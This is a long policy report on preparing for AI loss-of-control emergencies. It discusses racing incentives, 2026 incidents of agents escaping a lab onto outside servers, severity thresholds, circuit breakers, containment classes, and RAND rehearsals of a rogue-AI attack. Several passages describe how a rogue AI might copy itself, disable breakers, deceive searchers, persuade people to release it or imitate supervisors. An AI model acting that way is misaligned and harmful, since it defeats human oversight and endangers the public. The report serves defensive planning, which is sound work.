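INPO also had the government behind it. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but it had not improved enough. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the company's directors, and its leaders soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it could close a plant.

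Others also deserve some of the credit. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the presidential commission on the accident made recommendations on training, management and emergency planning. These gave companies a public list of things to fix. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. It also credits stronger enforcement after 1979, which it says a Republican Congress set out to weaken in the 1990s. Because all of this happened at once, nobody can say how well INPO would have done alone.

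AI developers depend on one another's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one could bring restrictions on all. American power companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by showing its faults to an inspector from Georgia. But AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor. They would also need an equivalent of the insurance rule, which made staying out of INPO expensive.

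### Why a shared catastrophe might not slow a race

Unlike the power companies, which had nothing to gain by running a dangerous reactor before anyone else did, AI developers might gain a great deal by being first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy an AI that can do any mental task a person can. The winner takes almost the whole prize, but if the AI turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

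Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the loss to each player in a catastrophe, and I the cost of the investment needed to deploy. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are

Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting while the rival goes first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is. Waiting doesn't protect a player, because the rival's AI would do it as much harm as its own would.

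Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 500 and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe. A player who goes first can expect to lose 150, and a player who waits can expect to lose 200. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each expects to lose 50 less by going first than by waiting. Now suppose a warning shot convinces them that each would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe. The expected loss becomes 1,950 for going first and 2,000 for waiting. The difference is still 50, so neither player changes its decision.

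A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. If a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first is better by 100 when D is 500, and by 550 when D is 5,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and notes that it is largest for the players who most fear a catastrophe.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy whatever happens. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, the choice would be between an expected loss of 150 and no loss, and a larger D would be a strong reason to wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND modelled that situation in 2025 and found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes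 players who have not yet started to race. They therefore disagree about whether competitors who are already racing can still expect restraint from each other, and algebra cannot settle that question.

The model also assumes that a warning shot changes only how bad people think a catastrophe would be. It might also change how likely they think one is. In the example, that change would stop both players from racing only if they came to believe that the AI had less than a 10% chance of being safe, and so no longer expected to collect the prize.

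Finally, the two payoffs apply to a single moment, when a player must either go first or let its rival do so. A player that knew its rival was a year behind could spend some of that year on safety research. Tan accepts that reliable checks on a rival's progress would make this possible, but warns of a sprint once the rival gets close.

On this account, a warning shot slows the race only if it changes what the players stand to gain or lose. Tan proposes a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. In the example, any deposit above 50 would make waiting the better choice. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, in which case the second player would need to receive about 42% of it. A country that had already won the race and expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to agree to either proposal, so the time to negotiate is while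 nobody is sure who will win. Someone would also have to collect the deposit, and no authority over two rival governments exists to do so.

### What can be traced to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and it showed that AI agents could cause greater harm. But the public and officials learned about it in stages, and some government bodies affected by other incidents heard nothing until September. Unlike the petrol shortage of 2021, it also did not interrupt most people's lives.

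The clearest consequences were inside OpenAI. Under a new rule, staff should pause a test unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. This corrects the exact mistake the company made in June, so the incidents almost certainly led to the rule. News that agents had reached a government health portal just as clearly led to the hearing in Australia's parliament. But holding a hearing isn't the same as acting on the problem, and OpenAI can withdraw its rule at any time.

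Laws are harder to attribute to the attack. California passed one in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attack cannot explain that law, which passed ten months earlier. Bills that legislators drafted before the attack and passed after it also need caution, because Kingdon's theory predicts that advocates will use an incident to promote what they already wanted. The attack may explain why such a bill passed, but not its contents.

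One way to separate the two is to ask whether a measure addresses something that went wrong in 2026. A deadline for notifying victims would address the reported delay in telling the Australian government about agents in its systems. California's law sets a deadline for notifying the state, which is useful, but notifying the state would not by itself warn a hospital or a foreign government.

It is also too early to say what will last. By mid-December 2026, five months had passed since the attack, as long as governments took to agree the treaties after Chernobyl. INPO took nine months and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. If DeLeo and colleagues are right that windows usually open after repeated events, the series of incidents in 2026 may matter more than the worst of them. But the series could also make action less likely if people come to see letters about stray AI agents as routine,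 like notices that a shop has lost their password.

### Which warnings persuade people to act

Politicians are more likely to keep working on a problem if voters care about it. In surveys, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but they rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should therefore talk less about human extinction and more about harms that people can picture in their own lives.

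The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This format forces people to choose, whereas people asked for ratings often rate everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike any they have experienced. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers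 reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't require anyone to sign a petition or go to a meeting. The rankings are also relative, so a message can come last without putting anyone off. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can matter a lot, and a single unpopular message pulled down the score for mental health. The team works for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so it has an interest in the question, though not an obvious reason to favour this answer. In its focus groups, people worried about their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

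The study also came before the incidents of 2026, which gave campaigners real examples of AI agents acting outside human control. None of its six themes covered a concrete message about loss of control, such as one about a hospital that loses its computers to a runaway AI. Such a message would be worth testing, because people mobilised by other harms may ask for other remedies. A campaign about jobs could win retraining schemes, and one about children could win age limits on chatbots, without giving any government the means to respond when an AI escapes.

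## What would an emergency plan for loss of control contain?

An emergency plan for loss of control would settle in advance what counts as an emergency, what to shut down and in what order, and how to tell when it is safe to reconnect. Researchers have proposed several frameworks since 2025. These cover containment in the most detail but are weakest on when to begin it, although every later step depends on that decision. The most drastic measures they consider, such as shutting down the whole internet, would probably not work.

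### Detection, escalation and containment

Somani and colleagues found gaps in each phase of a response. In detection, experts disagree on which abilities would let an AI escape control and on the best warning signs. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and once a developer releases a model for download, other people can modify it with little oversight. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on detection criteria, and governments to track computing resources. Tracking would also help after an escape, because responders would need to know which machines could run the AI.

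Somani and colleagues' most important finding about escalation is that there is no clear threshold for an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also lack a consistent approach to raising the alarm. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and practise escalation protocols, that employees have protected ways to report concerns, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

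Lawmakers have since made some reporting compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California gives developers 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. A voluntary European Union code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In July 2026, agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours, so a company could meet any of these deadlines and still report too late. Officials also need a rule for what to do once they receive a report.

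Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential for containment but perhaps insufficient. Even good measures may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so developers should prepare fast, flexible measures.

Those measures require security specialists, who were scarce by late 2026. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that on 29 October the Israeli security firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Most of the 16 companies surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches that month. If an AI attacked many organisations at once, they would compete for the same few specialists, so a plan should specify who gets help first.

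### When does an incident become an emergency?

The United States has had a severity scale for cyber incidents since President Obama issued one in July 2016. Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) compares its colours to those of the country's old terror alerts. The scale works with a national response plan, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps up to date.

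| Level | Incident | What the plan provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or trivial | Nothing |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider effects | Nothing |
| 2, yellow | May have wider effects | Some coordination between agencies |
| 3, orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on security, public safety or the economy | Usually full coordination |
| 4, red | Likely to have serious effects | The same as orange |
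| 5, black | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure, stable government or lives | The same as orange |

In November 2026, news reports described American plans for a "black" attack. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), relaying a Newsweek story, explains that these plans were the existing 2016 plan and a draft update that CISA had already published for comment in December 2024.

The most important step in CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is from yellow to orange. An orange incident counts as "significant", and the lead agencies may form a group to coordinate the response, although CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that CISA lacks clear power to direct the other agencies. A black incident is more urgent but brings in no further structures. CISA stresses that the plan is not a step-by-step manual and is voluntary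 outside the federal government. The plan also covers only the computer side of an incident, so if an attack cut off a city's water, other plans would govern the supply of drinking water.

A threshold does not help if incidents that need coordination fall below it. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examines three cases. Two affected the whole country but did not qualify as significant, which severely hampered coordination.

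The scale also ranks incidents by harm, which works better for data theft than for an AI that is quietly copying itself. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have rated no higher than yellow, because it affected one company's servers and did the public little damage. Yet it involved about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone. A trigger for AI should therefore depend on behaviour as well as harm. For example, a government could treat any AI running outside its developer's control as orange until someone showed that the danger was small. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule works in the same way inside the company. There would be false alarms, but at the orange level they would take up little more than some officials' time. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in the exercises also put thresholds agreed in advance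 among their priorities.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose a scale made for AI. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a chart according to severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), and divided them into three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm but falls short of the economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event.
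- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though not impossible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Persistence is a useful addition, because a brief failure that costs a billion dollars needs a different response from one that nobody can stop. But Stix and colleagues used economic impact to estimate both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot properly separate the two. They also describe the boundaries between the three degrees as inexact. An official could use the degrees to explain an incident to a minister, but probably not to decide, as an incident unfolds, whether to alert the minister.

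In China, a national standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the phases Chinese law sets for all emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan of February 2025 had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific precautions for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. A trigger based on ability gives the most warning, but it provides no instructions for dealing with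 a model that has already escaped.

Gruetzemacher briefly describes two 2026 analyses by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience. One examines gaps in how the British government handles the risk of losing control of AI. The other sets out conditions for losing control, which concern whether an AI's aims match what people intended, whether it accepts correction, and how much power it has. Responders could use these conditions as a checklist on the first day of an emergency, when they have little idea how much harm to expect. The July agents pursued an aim that OpenAI had not intended, but OpenAI could stop them and they controlled nothing the public depended on.

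### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's own framework, from May 2026, goes further than the others on what to do after the alarm. For accidental failures it relies on circuit breakers, which separate systems automatically until people understand what went wrong. Electricity grids disconnect this way when the current's frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. With AI, a company could install switches that halt its own agents, a government could order emergency shutdowns across an industry, and several countries could agree to cut the links between them at the same time.

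Gruetzemacher wants systems to disconnect by default if the breaker protecting them is compromised. An attacker could then take a hospital offline just by damaging its breaker, so the hospital would need a way to operate manually whenever the breaker tripped.

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an adversarial system with escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe steps that need approval from higher up. The idea comes from the "escalation ladders" of nuclear strategy. A nuclear power escalates partly to send its opponent a message, but the main purpose here is to keep each measure in proportion to the threat and make sure the right person has authorised it. Responders should keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, whereas circuit breakers should reset quickly. Circuit breakers are also easier to introduce, because companies and regulators already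 use similar devices, while a government would need national-security powers to close down networks.

Responders who mistook an attack by a rogue AI for an accident might reset a circuit breaker and let the AI back in. A cautious plan would let breakers trip automatically but not allow them to be reset until someone had looked for signs of an intelligent adversary. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while specialists check them.

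### One incident through the three classes

Gruetzemacher divides containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for instance by closing groups of data centres, cutting network connections or disabling robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as electricity, over a wide area.

Suppose an AI agent in one data centre writes malicious programs that exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and spreads them across the internet. In Gruetzemacher's version, people detect the agent and stop it, then either give up testing the model or test it somewhere more secure. This is a Class 0 response, although the malicious programs may continue to do serious damage.

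Now suppose that investigators find signs a week later that the agent had copied itself to rented machines in four countries. They have to decide whether to move to Class 1. Gruetzemacher's rule is that the damage needed to justify a class of measures should be roughly as large as the damage those measures would cause. It is possible to make this more precise. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it would do if nobody acted, s the share of that harm that the shutdown would prevent, and K the harm from the shutdown itself. Acting is worthwhile if

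p × s × H > K

Suppose the investigators think there is a 30% chance that the copies exist, that the copies would do $400 billion of damage, and that a shutdown would prevent three quarters of it. A shutdown would then prevent $90 billion of damage on average. If it cost $50 billion, it would be worth ordering even though the copies probably don't exist. With the same probability and effectiveness, any measure is worthwhile only if the damage the AI threatens is more than about 4.4 times the measure's cost.

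| Class | Measure in the example | Assumed cost | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate one data centre | $20 million | About $90 million |
| 1 | Close clusters and cut networks in four countries | $50 billion | About $220 billion |
| 2 | Shut down electricity over a wide area | $10 trillion | About $44 trillion |

The costs are invented, and money is a poor measure of a blackout that would cut off food, water and medical care. But the table shows why Class 2 is so hard to justify on suspicion alone. If the threat were certain, the harm needed to justify Class 2 would fall from $44 trillion to about $13 trillion. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose control altogether, and asks for extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. The people with authority might be unreachable in an emergency that severe, so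 Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility of instructions to shut down if no orders arrive. Such instructions would be very dangerous if an AI could cut off the orders.

The example also shows a problem with Gruetzemacher's rule, which is based on the damage already done. The agent might have done only $1 billion of damage by the time investigators found signs of copies. If they waited for the total to reach the $50 billion that a shutdown would cost, the AI would have time to spread much further. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on machines that people can identify. To act during that period, planners would have to base the threshold on expected damage, which is harder to defend in public than basing it on damage that has already happened.

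### Removing the AI before reconnecting

After an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever allowed the systems to trigger one another. But an adversarial AI might still be running inside the contained area, where it could deceive the people looking for it or try to persuade them to let it out. The surest remedy Gruetzemacher gives is to replace the computers and network equipment, or to leave some of the containment in place permanently. Almost nobody would choose to do this across a whole country unless the damage was already close to existential, but it is more realistic for one organisation. OpenAI rebuilt its affected research systems from scratch in July, and a power company could do the same if it had kept clean equipment in storage.

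### Could anyone stop a rogue AI everywhere at once?

If an AI had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe, a government might look for a single measure that would reach every copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

| Option | Why it may fail | Harm to bystanders | Why other states matter |
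|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics | Nobody can predict how much equipment would survive | Loss of power and communications | Nuclear powers might retaliate |
| A global internet shutdown | The internet has many alternative routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and much else | Much of the infrastructure is abroad |
| AI tools that attack the rogue AI | They are speculative and might be no match for it | The tools could themselves get out of control | They would have to run on computers abroad |

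Vermeer considers the nuclear option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. It would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other countries, including allies. It would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people. If the AI had protected equipment or stored backups, it could recover while people still lacked the computers and electricity they needed to fight it.

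Shutting down the internet would have a similar drawback. At best it would keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would then have to find and delete those copies without the internet.

Some AI tools would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would hunt it down. Both kinds are more targeted than the other options, but Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI. It would also have to enter other people's computers. Canadian law kept the defenders against the Conficker worm from sending a cure into infected computers, and a government that found another country's AI in its networks might well treat it as an attack.

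Vermeer chose these options because one country might be able to use them alone, but found that it mostly could not. The paper concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention matters even more. It leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be an important part of any strategy. The conclusion about reliability therefore applies only to last resorts.

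### Making a shutdown survivable

Preparation can also reduce the harm a shutdown does. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment measures, and prioritizes supplies of food and medicine and backup power. In the example above, a $50 billion shutdown is worth ordering only if the copies are more than about 17% likely to exist. If stockpiles and manual procedures cut its cost to $20 billion, that threshold would fall to about 7%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence and might act sooner, which would matter more than anything else if the AI was still spreading.

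Some of this work has begun for other reasons. In May 2026, CISA told electric utilities and other operators to plan for a conflict in which they lose the internet, telephones and outside suppliers while intruders are already inside the networks that run their equipment (Castellanos, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*). CISA had hostile countries in mind, but a utility that can run without the internet could also stay disconnected during a search for a rogue AI.

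Gruetzemacher also wants people to be able to regain control however capable the AI is. Power stations would keep a physical off switch that nobody could override through a network, and two people would have to be present to restart them. Robots would stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission to operate. Gruetzemacher reasons that engineers don't have to outwit a superior intelligence if they can make it depend on something no intelligence can get around, such as a broken circuit. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post replying to a similar argument from RAND, is less optimistic because an AI blocked by a physical switch could still try to persuade the person standing next to it. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain possible, but it is less reliable than hacking and gives people more chances to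 notice. A larger difficulty is that engineers would have to find every way control could be permanently lost, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could do this.

Gruetzemacher adds that resilience might deter an AI from trying to take control, since its plans would be less certain to succeed. This would work only on a system that weighed its chances cautiously, and an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

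Resilience is easier to justify if smaller failures are common. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. The theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with closely interdependent parts, because nobody can foresee how separate failures will combine. Adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems should make these accidents more frequent. Jackson argues that a country that handles them well could eventually gain more from AI than a country that developed it first. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, but it gives a reason to pay for the same backup systems even to people who doubt that an AI will ever escape control.

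### One plan for every disaster, or a plan for this one?

Many emergency managers favour all-hazards planning, in which one general plan covers every kind of disaster. Whatever the cause, officials have to warn people, feed and shelter them, keep hospitals open and coordinate many agencies. A general plan also helps with disasters that nobody predicted. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism, and many critics partly blamed this focus for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

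Supporters of plans for specific threats reply that general plans leave out what makes each threat different. Under a general plan, everyone should share information widely and keep communications open. Against a rogue AI, responders might instead have to cut communications, keep some methods secret, verify one another's identity and decide when the AI was gone. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, warns that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and recommends that international bodies keep ready-made tools for particular situations.

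CISA's October 2026 strategy gives all-hazards approaches lower priority. That may improve plans for attacks on computers, but it could weaken the response to a rogue AI. If officials shut down networks or electricity to contain an AI, most of the work of keeping people alive would be the same as after a hurricane. CISA's own draft plan for cyber incidents relies on general emergency doctrine to connect the technical response with the physical one. It would probably be sensible to have a general plan for looking after people affected by a shutdown, with a short supplement for the few decisions specific to AI.

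### Plans that nobody could carry out

Clarke, the sociologist who argued that panic is rare, is also sceptical of plans for disasters that nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he called some of them "fantasy documents", which organisations write to show that they are in control when they have no real basis for the claim. These plans often treat an unknown danger like a familiar one. American officials, for example, planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear war much as they would before a hurricane. The companies that shipped oil through Valdez in Alaska had a plan for a very large spill, but when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, the first equipment took more than twice as long to arrive as promised. Clarke's most serious charge is that such plans lead regulators and the public to allow risky activities that they might otherwise have stopped.

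Plans for loss of control are open to the same criticism. A circuit breaker for AI may look reliable because stock exchanges and reactors have similar devices, but a rogue AI, unlike a falling market or an overheating reactor, might try to disable it. A developer could also cite its emergency plan to justify releasing a model that would be safer unreleased. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework needs much more work before anyone could use it. The framework omits detection, the checks needed to confirm an incident, and international coordination.

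The usual defence of emergency planning is that the people who write a plan get to know one another, which is valuable even if the plan is not. Quarantelli and other disaster researchers have long treated planning as a continuing process rather than a document. The defenders against the Conficker worm moved much faster once they had an organisation, and OpenAI and Hugging Face might have compared evidence sooner in July 2026 if their security staff had already known one another.

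This is a good reason to plan, but it doesn't answer Clarke's criticism, since people can get to know one another without promising more than they can do. Planners could avoid overpromising by marking which steps people have carried out before, such as isolating a data centre or running a hospital on paper records, and which nobody has tried, such as clearing an AI from a country's home computers.

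## Who would be in charge, and what have rehearsals shown?

An emergency plan has to name the people who will give orders. American emergency services do this with a standard method called incident command, which works well among trained crews who know one another. It would be harder to use against a rogue AI, because private companies own most of the computers and no single official has clear authority over all of them. In rehearsals, players have struggled most with attribution, or establishing who or what caused an attack. Mistaking a rogue AI for a hostile country could lead them to choose the worst response.

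### How incident command works

In autumn 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. The fire services that fought them used different names for the same equipment, often could not reach one another by radio, and had no agreed way to decide who was in charge. Some supervisors had far too many people reporting to them. Federal, state and local fire services spent much of the 1970s designing a common system, which other emergency services later copied.

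Under incident command, a single incident commander is responsible for the whole response. Up to four chiefs report to the commander: one runs operations, one gathers information and drafts plans, one finds supplies and one tracks costs. At a small fire, the first officer to arrive does all of these jobs and hands them over as other people turn up. Everyone has exactly one supervisor, and each supervisor manages between three and seven people, ideally five, a limit known as the span of control. This limit keeps supervisors from being overwhelmed, but it adds layers of management. With a span of five, an order has to travel down three levels to reach 125 people and five to reach 3,125.

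When several agencies have legal authority over an emergency, they can form a unified command. Representatives from each agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Each agency keeps its legal powers, but crews in the field receive one set of instructions.

A unified command can include a private company, even the one that caused the emergency. American rules for oil spills give the responsible company a place beside the Coast Guard and the affected state. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the response needed BP because it had engineers and equipment that the government lacked. But BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over how much oil was escaping. If an AI escaped, its developer would similarly be needed in the command for its expertise and equipment, and someone independent would need to check what the developer told the others.

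### Command or coordination?

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large California fire department in 2001 and found that incident command was more flexible than its organisation charts suggest. Firefighters switched roles and added or removed parts of the structure as a fire changed. A junior person with the right expertise could temporarily make decisions. Crews also improvised, but within limits that everyone understood from training together.

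Few other responders have that background. In 2006, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined how federal search-and-rescue teams had used incident command in disasters. Incident command worked best when its users already belonged to a community, their tasks were fairly routine, and few new groups had formed. The US government was then making it the national standard for every kind of emergency, and the researchers doubted that this would succeed.

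The response to a rogue AI would meet few of these conditions. Security specialists at the largest AI and cloud companies may know one another, but most have never worked with a hospital manager or a foreign internet registry. None of them has a routine for deleting an AI from thousands of computers.

The disaster sociologists Dynes and Quarantelli had a more basic objection. Dynes argued in 1994 that planners had borrowed a military picture of disasters, in which everything falls into chaos until somebody takes command. Since most people and organisations continue to behave sensibly, he thought planners should help them coordinate as independent groups. The defenders against the Conficker worm worked much this way, without a commander. They won the cooperation of foreign registries but also made mistakes that clearly assigned duties might have prevented.

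Both sides are probably right about different tasks. If power companies had to disconnect in a particular order to avoid damaging the grid, someone would need to direct them. If nobody knew how the AI was spreading, researchers at many companies would learn more by exchanging evidence freely than by waiting for instructions.

Incident command also helps against an AI that can imitate people. Each person has one supervisor, so an engineer has good reason to question an order from anyone else, though the AI might imitate the supervisor too.

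### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

Over two months beginning in spring 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) ran four two-hour rehearsals of an attack by rogue AI agents. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and experts briefed the players and answered questions.

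About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts at RAND or elsewhere. The mix of officials and analysts varied a lot between groups. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has taken over driverless cars, drones, robots and the equipment that controls water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. They have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

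In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. Nobody controls the agents, which do not communicate and have no known motive.

In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
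|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall a move against Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

The first and third responses conflict. A government that is moving warships towards the Taiwan Strait can hardly ask China for access to its networks on the same day. If the government waits until it is certain who or what is responsible, a hostile country has time to strike again, or a rogue AI has time to copy itself.

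It is possible to state how confident officials would need to be. Let q be the probability that China is responsible and 1 − q the probability that a rogue AI is. Let A be the harm from cooperating with China when it is in fact the attacker, and B the harm from mobilising against China when the attacker is an AI. Mobilising is better only if

qA > (1 − q)B, or q > B/(A + B)

If mobilising by mistake would do three times as much harm as cooperating by mistake, officials should be more than 75% sure before they mobilise. Nobody could measure these harms during a crisis, but the calculation shows why a suspicion only slightly above 50% may be a poor reason to act.

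The players also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These would give investigators time without committing the government to a war or a partnership.

### Why the attacker may be hard to name

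The exercise made attribution easier than it would be in practice, because the players received the answer after a week. OpenAI needed nine days to identify its own agents in July 2026, even though it had all the records. Investigators might take much longer if the developer was in a rival country and did not want to help.

The suspects in the table also overlap. If agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and attacked American power stations, investigators could correctly trace the attack to computers in China even though no one there had ordered it. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a way to tell whether an attack was accidental or deliberate. Technical evidence might show which model the agents ran on and where they started, but it would show less about what anyone had intended. Officials would need to ask the company or its government and decide whether to believe the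 answer.

Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Using the companies' help would create a conflict of interest if one of them was under suspicion. Investigators could reduce this conflict by asking at least two competing companies to examine the evidence separately.

### What the players could not do

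In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They did not know which robots and control systems were in use, who had made them, or which were most vulnerable. They fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security had already defined when they looked for a list of infrastructure to protect. They also could not find out how much a shutdown would harm the economy.

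Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about what people should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others replied that crowds might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised most telephone and internet networks, so the government might have no reliable way to give instructions.

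By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But that judgement depended on the scenario, in which the agents had already spread everywhere. They might have judged differently if the second turn had described agents in a few dozen data centres.

The method also influenced the findings. RAND's notetakers listened for key issues, capabilities the players wished they had and plans they wanted someone to write, so it is unsurprising that the players seemed to want more capabilities and plans. The disagreement over China is more informative because it arose from the players' own reasoning and came up in every run.

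### Rehearsals with other adversaries

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven more two-hour games, called the societal-warfare games. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, again acted as the president's senior advisers. This time the adversary was China, which spread messages that played on Americans' fears that AI is unsafe and will take jobs. Physical attacks on AI facilities followed. According to another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond.

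Players thought the hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This is plausible, but no members of the public took part, so it is the players' opinion, not an experimental result. The players also noticed that a mayor or state governor might face the trouble first, without a clear way to reach federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved. That weakness would matter just as much if the messages came from a rogue AI.

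The US government held an earlier exercise in June 2024, when CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise (a rehearsal by discussion) on AI security incidents with private companies. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. They practised sharing information about a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system, rather than an attack carried out by such a system. CISA used the exercise to help write a playbook for reporting and sharing information about AI security incidents.

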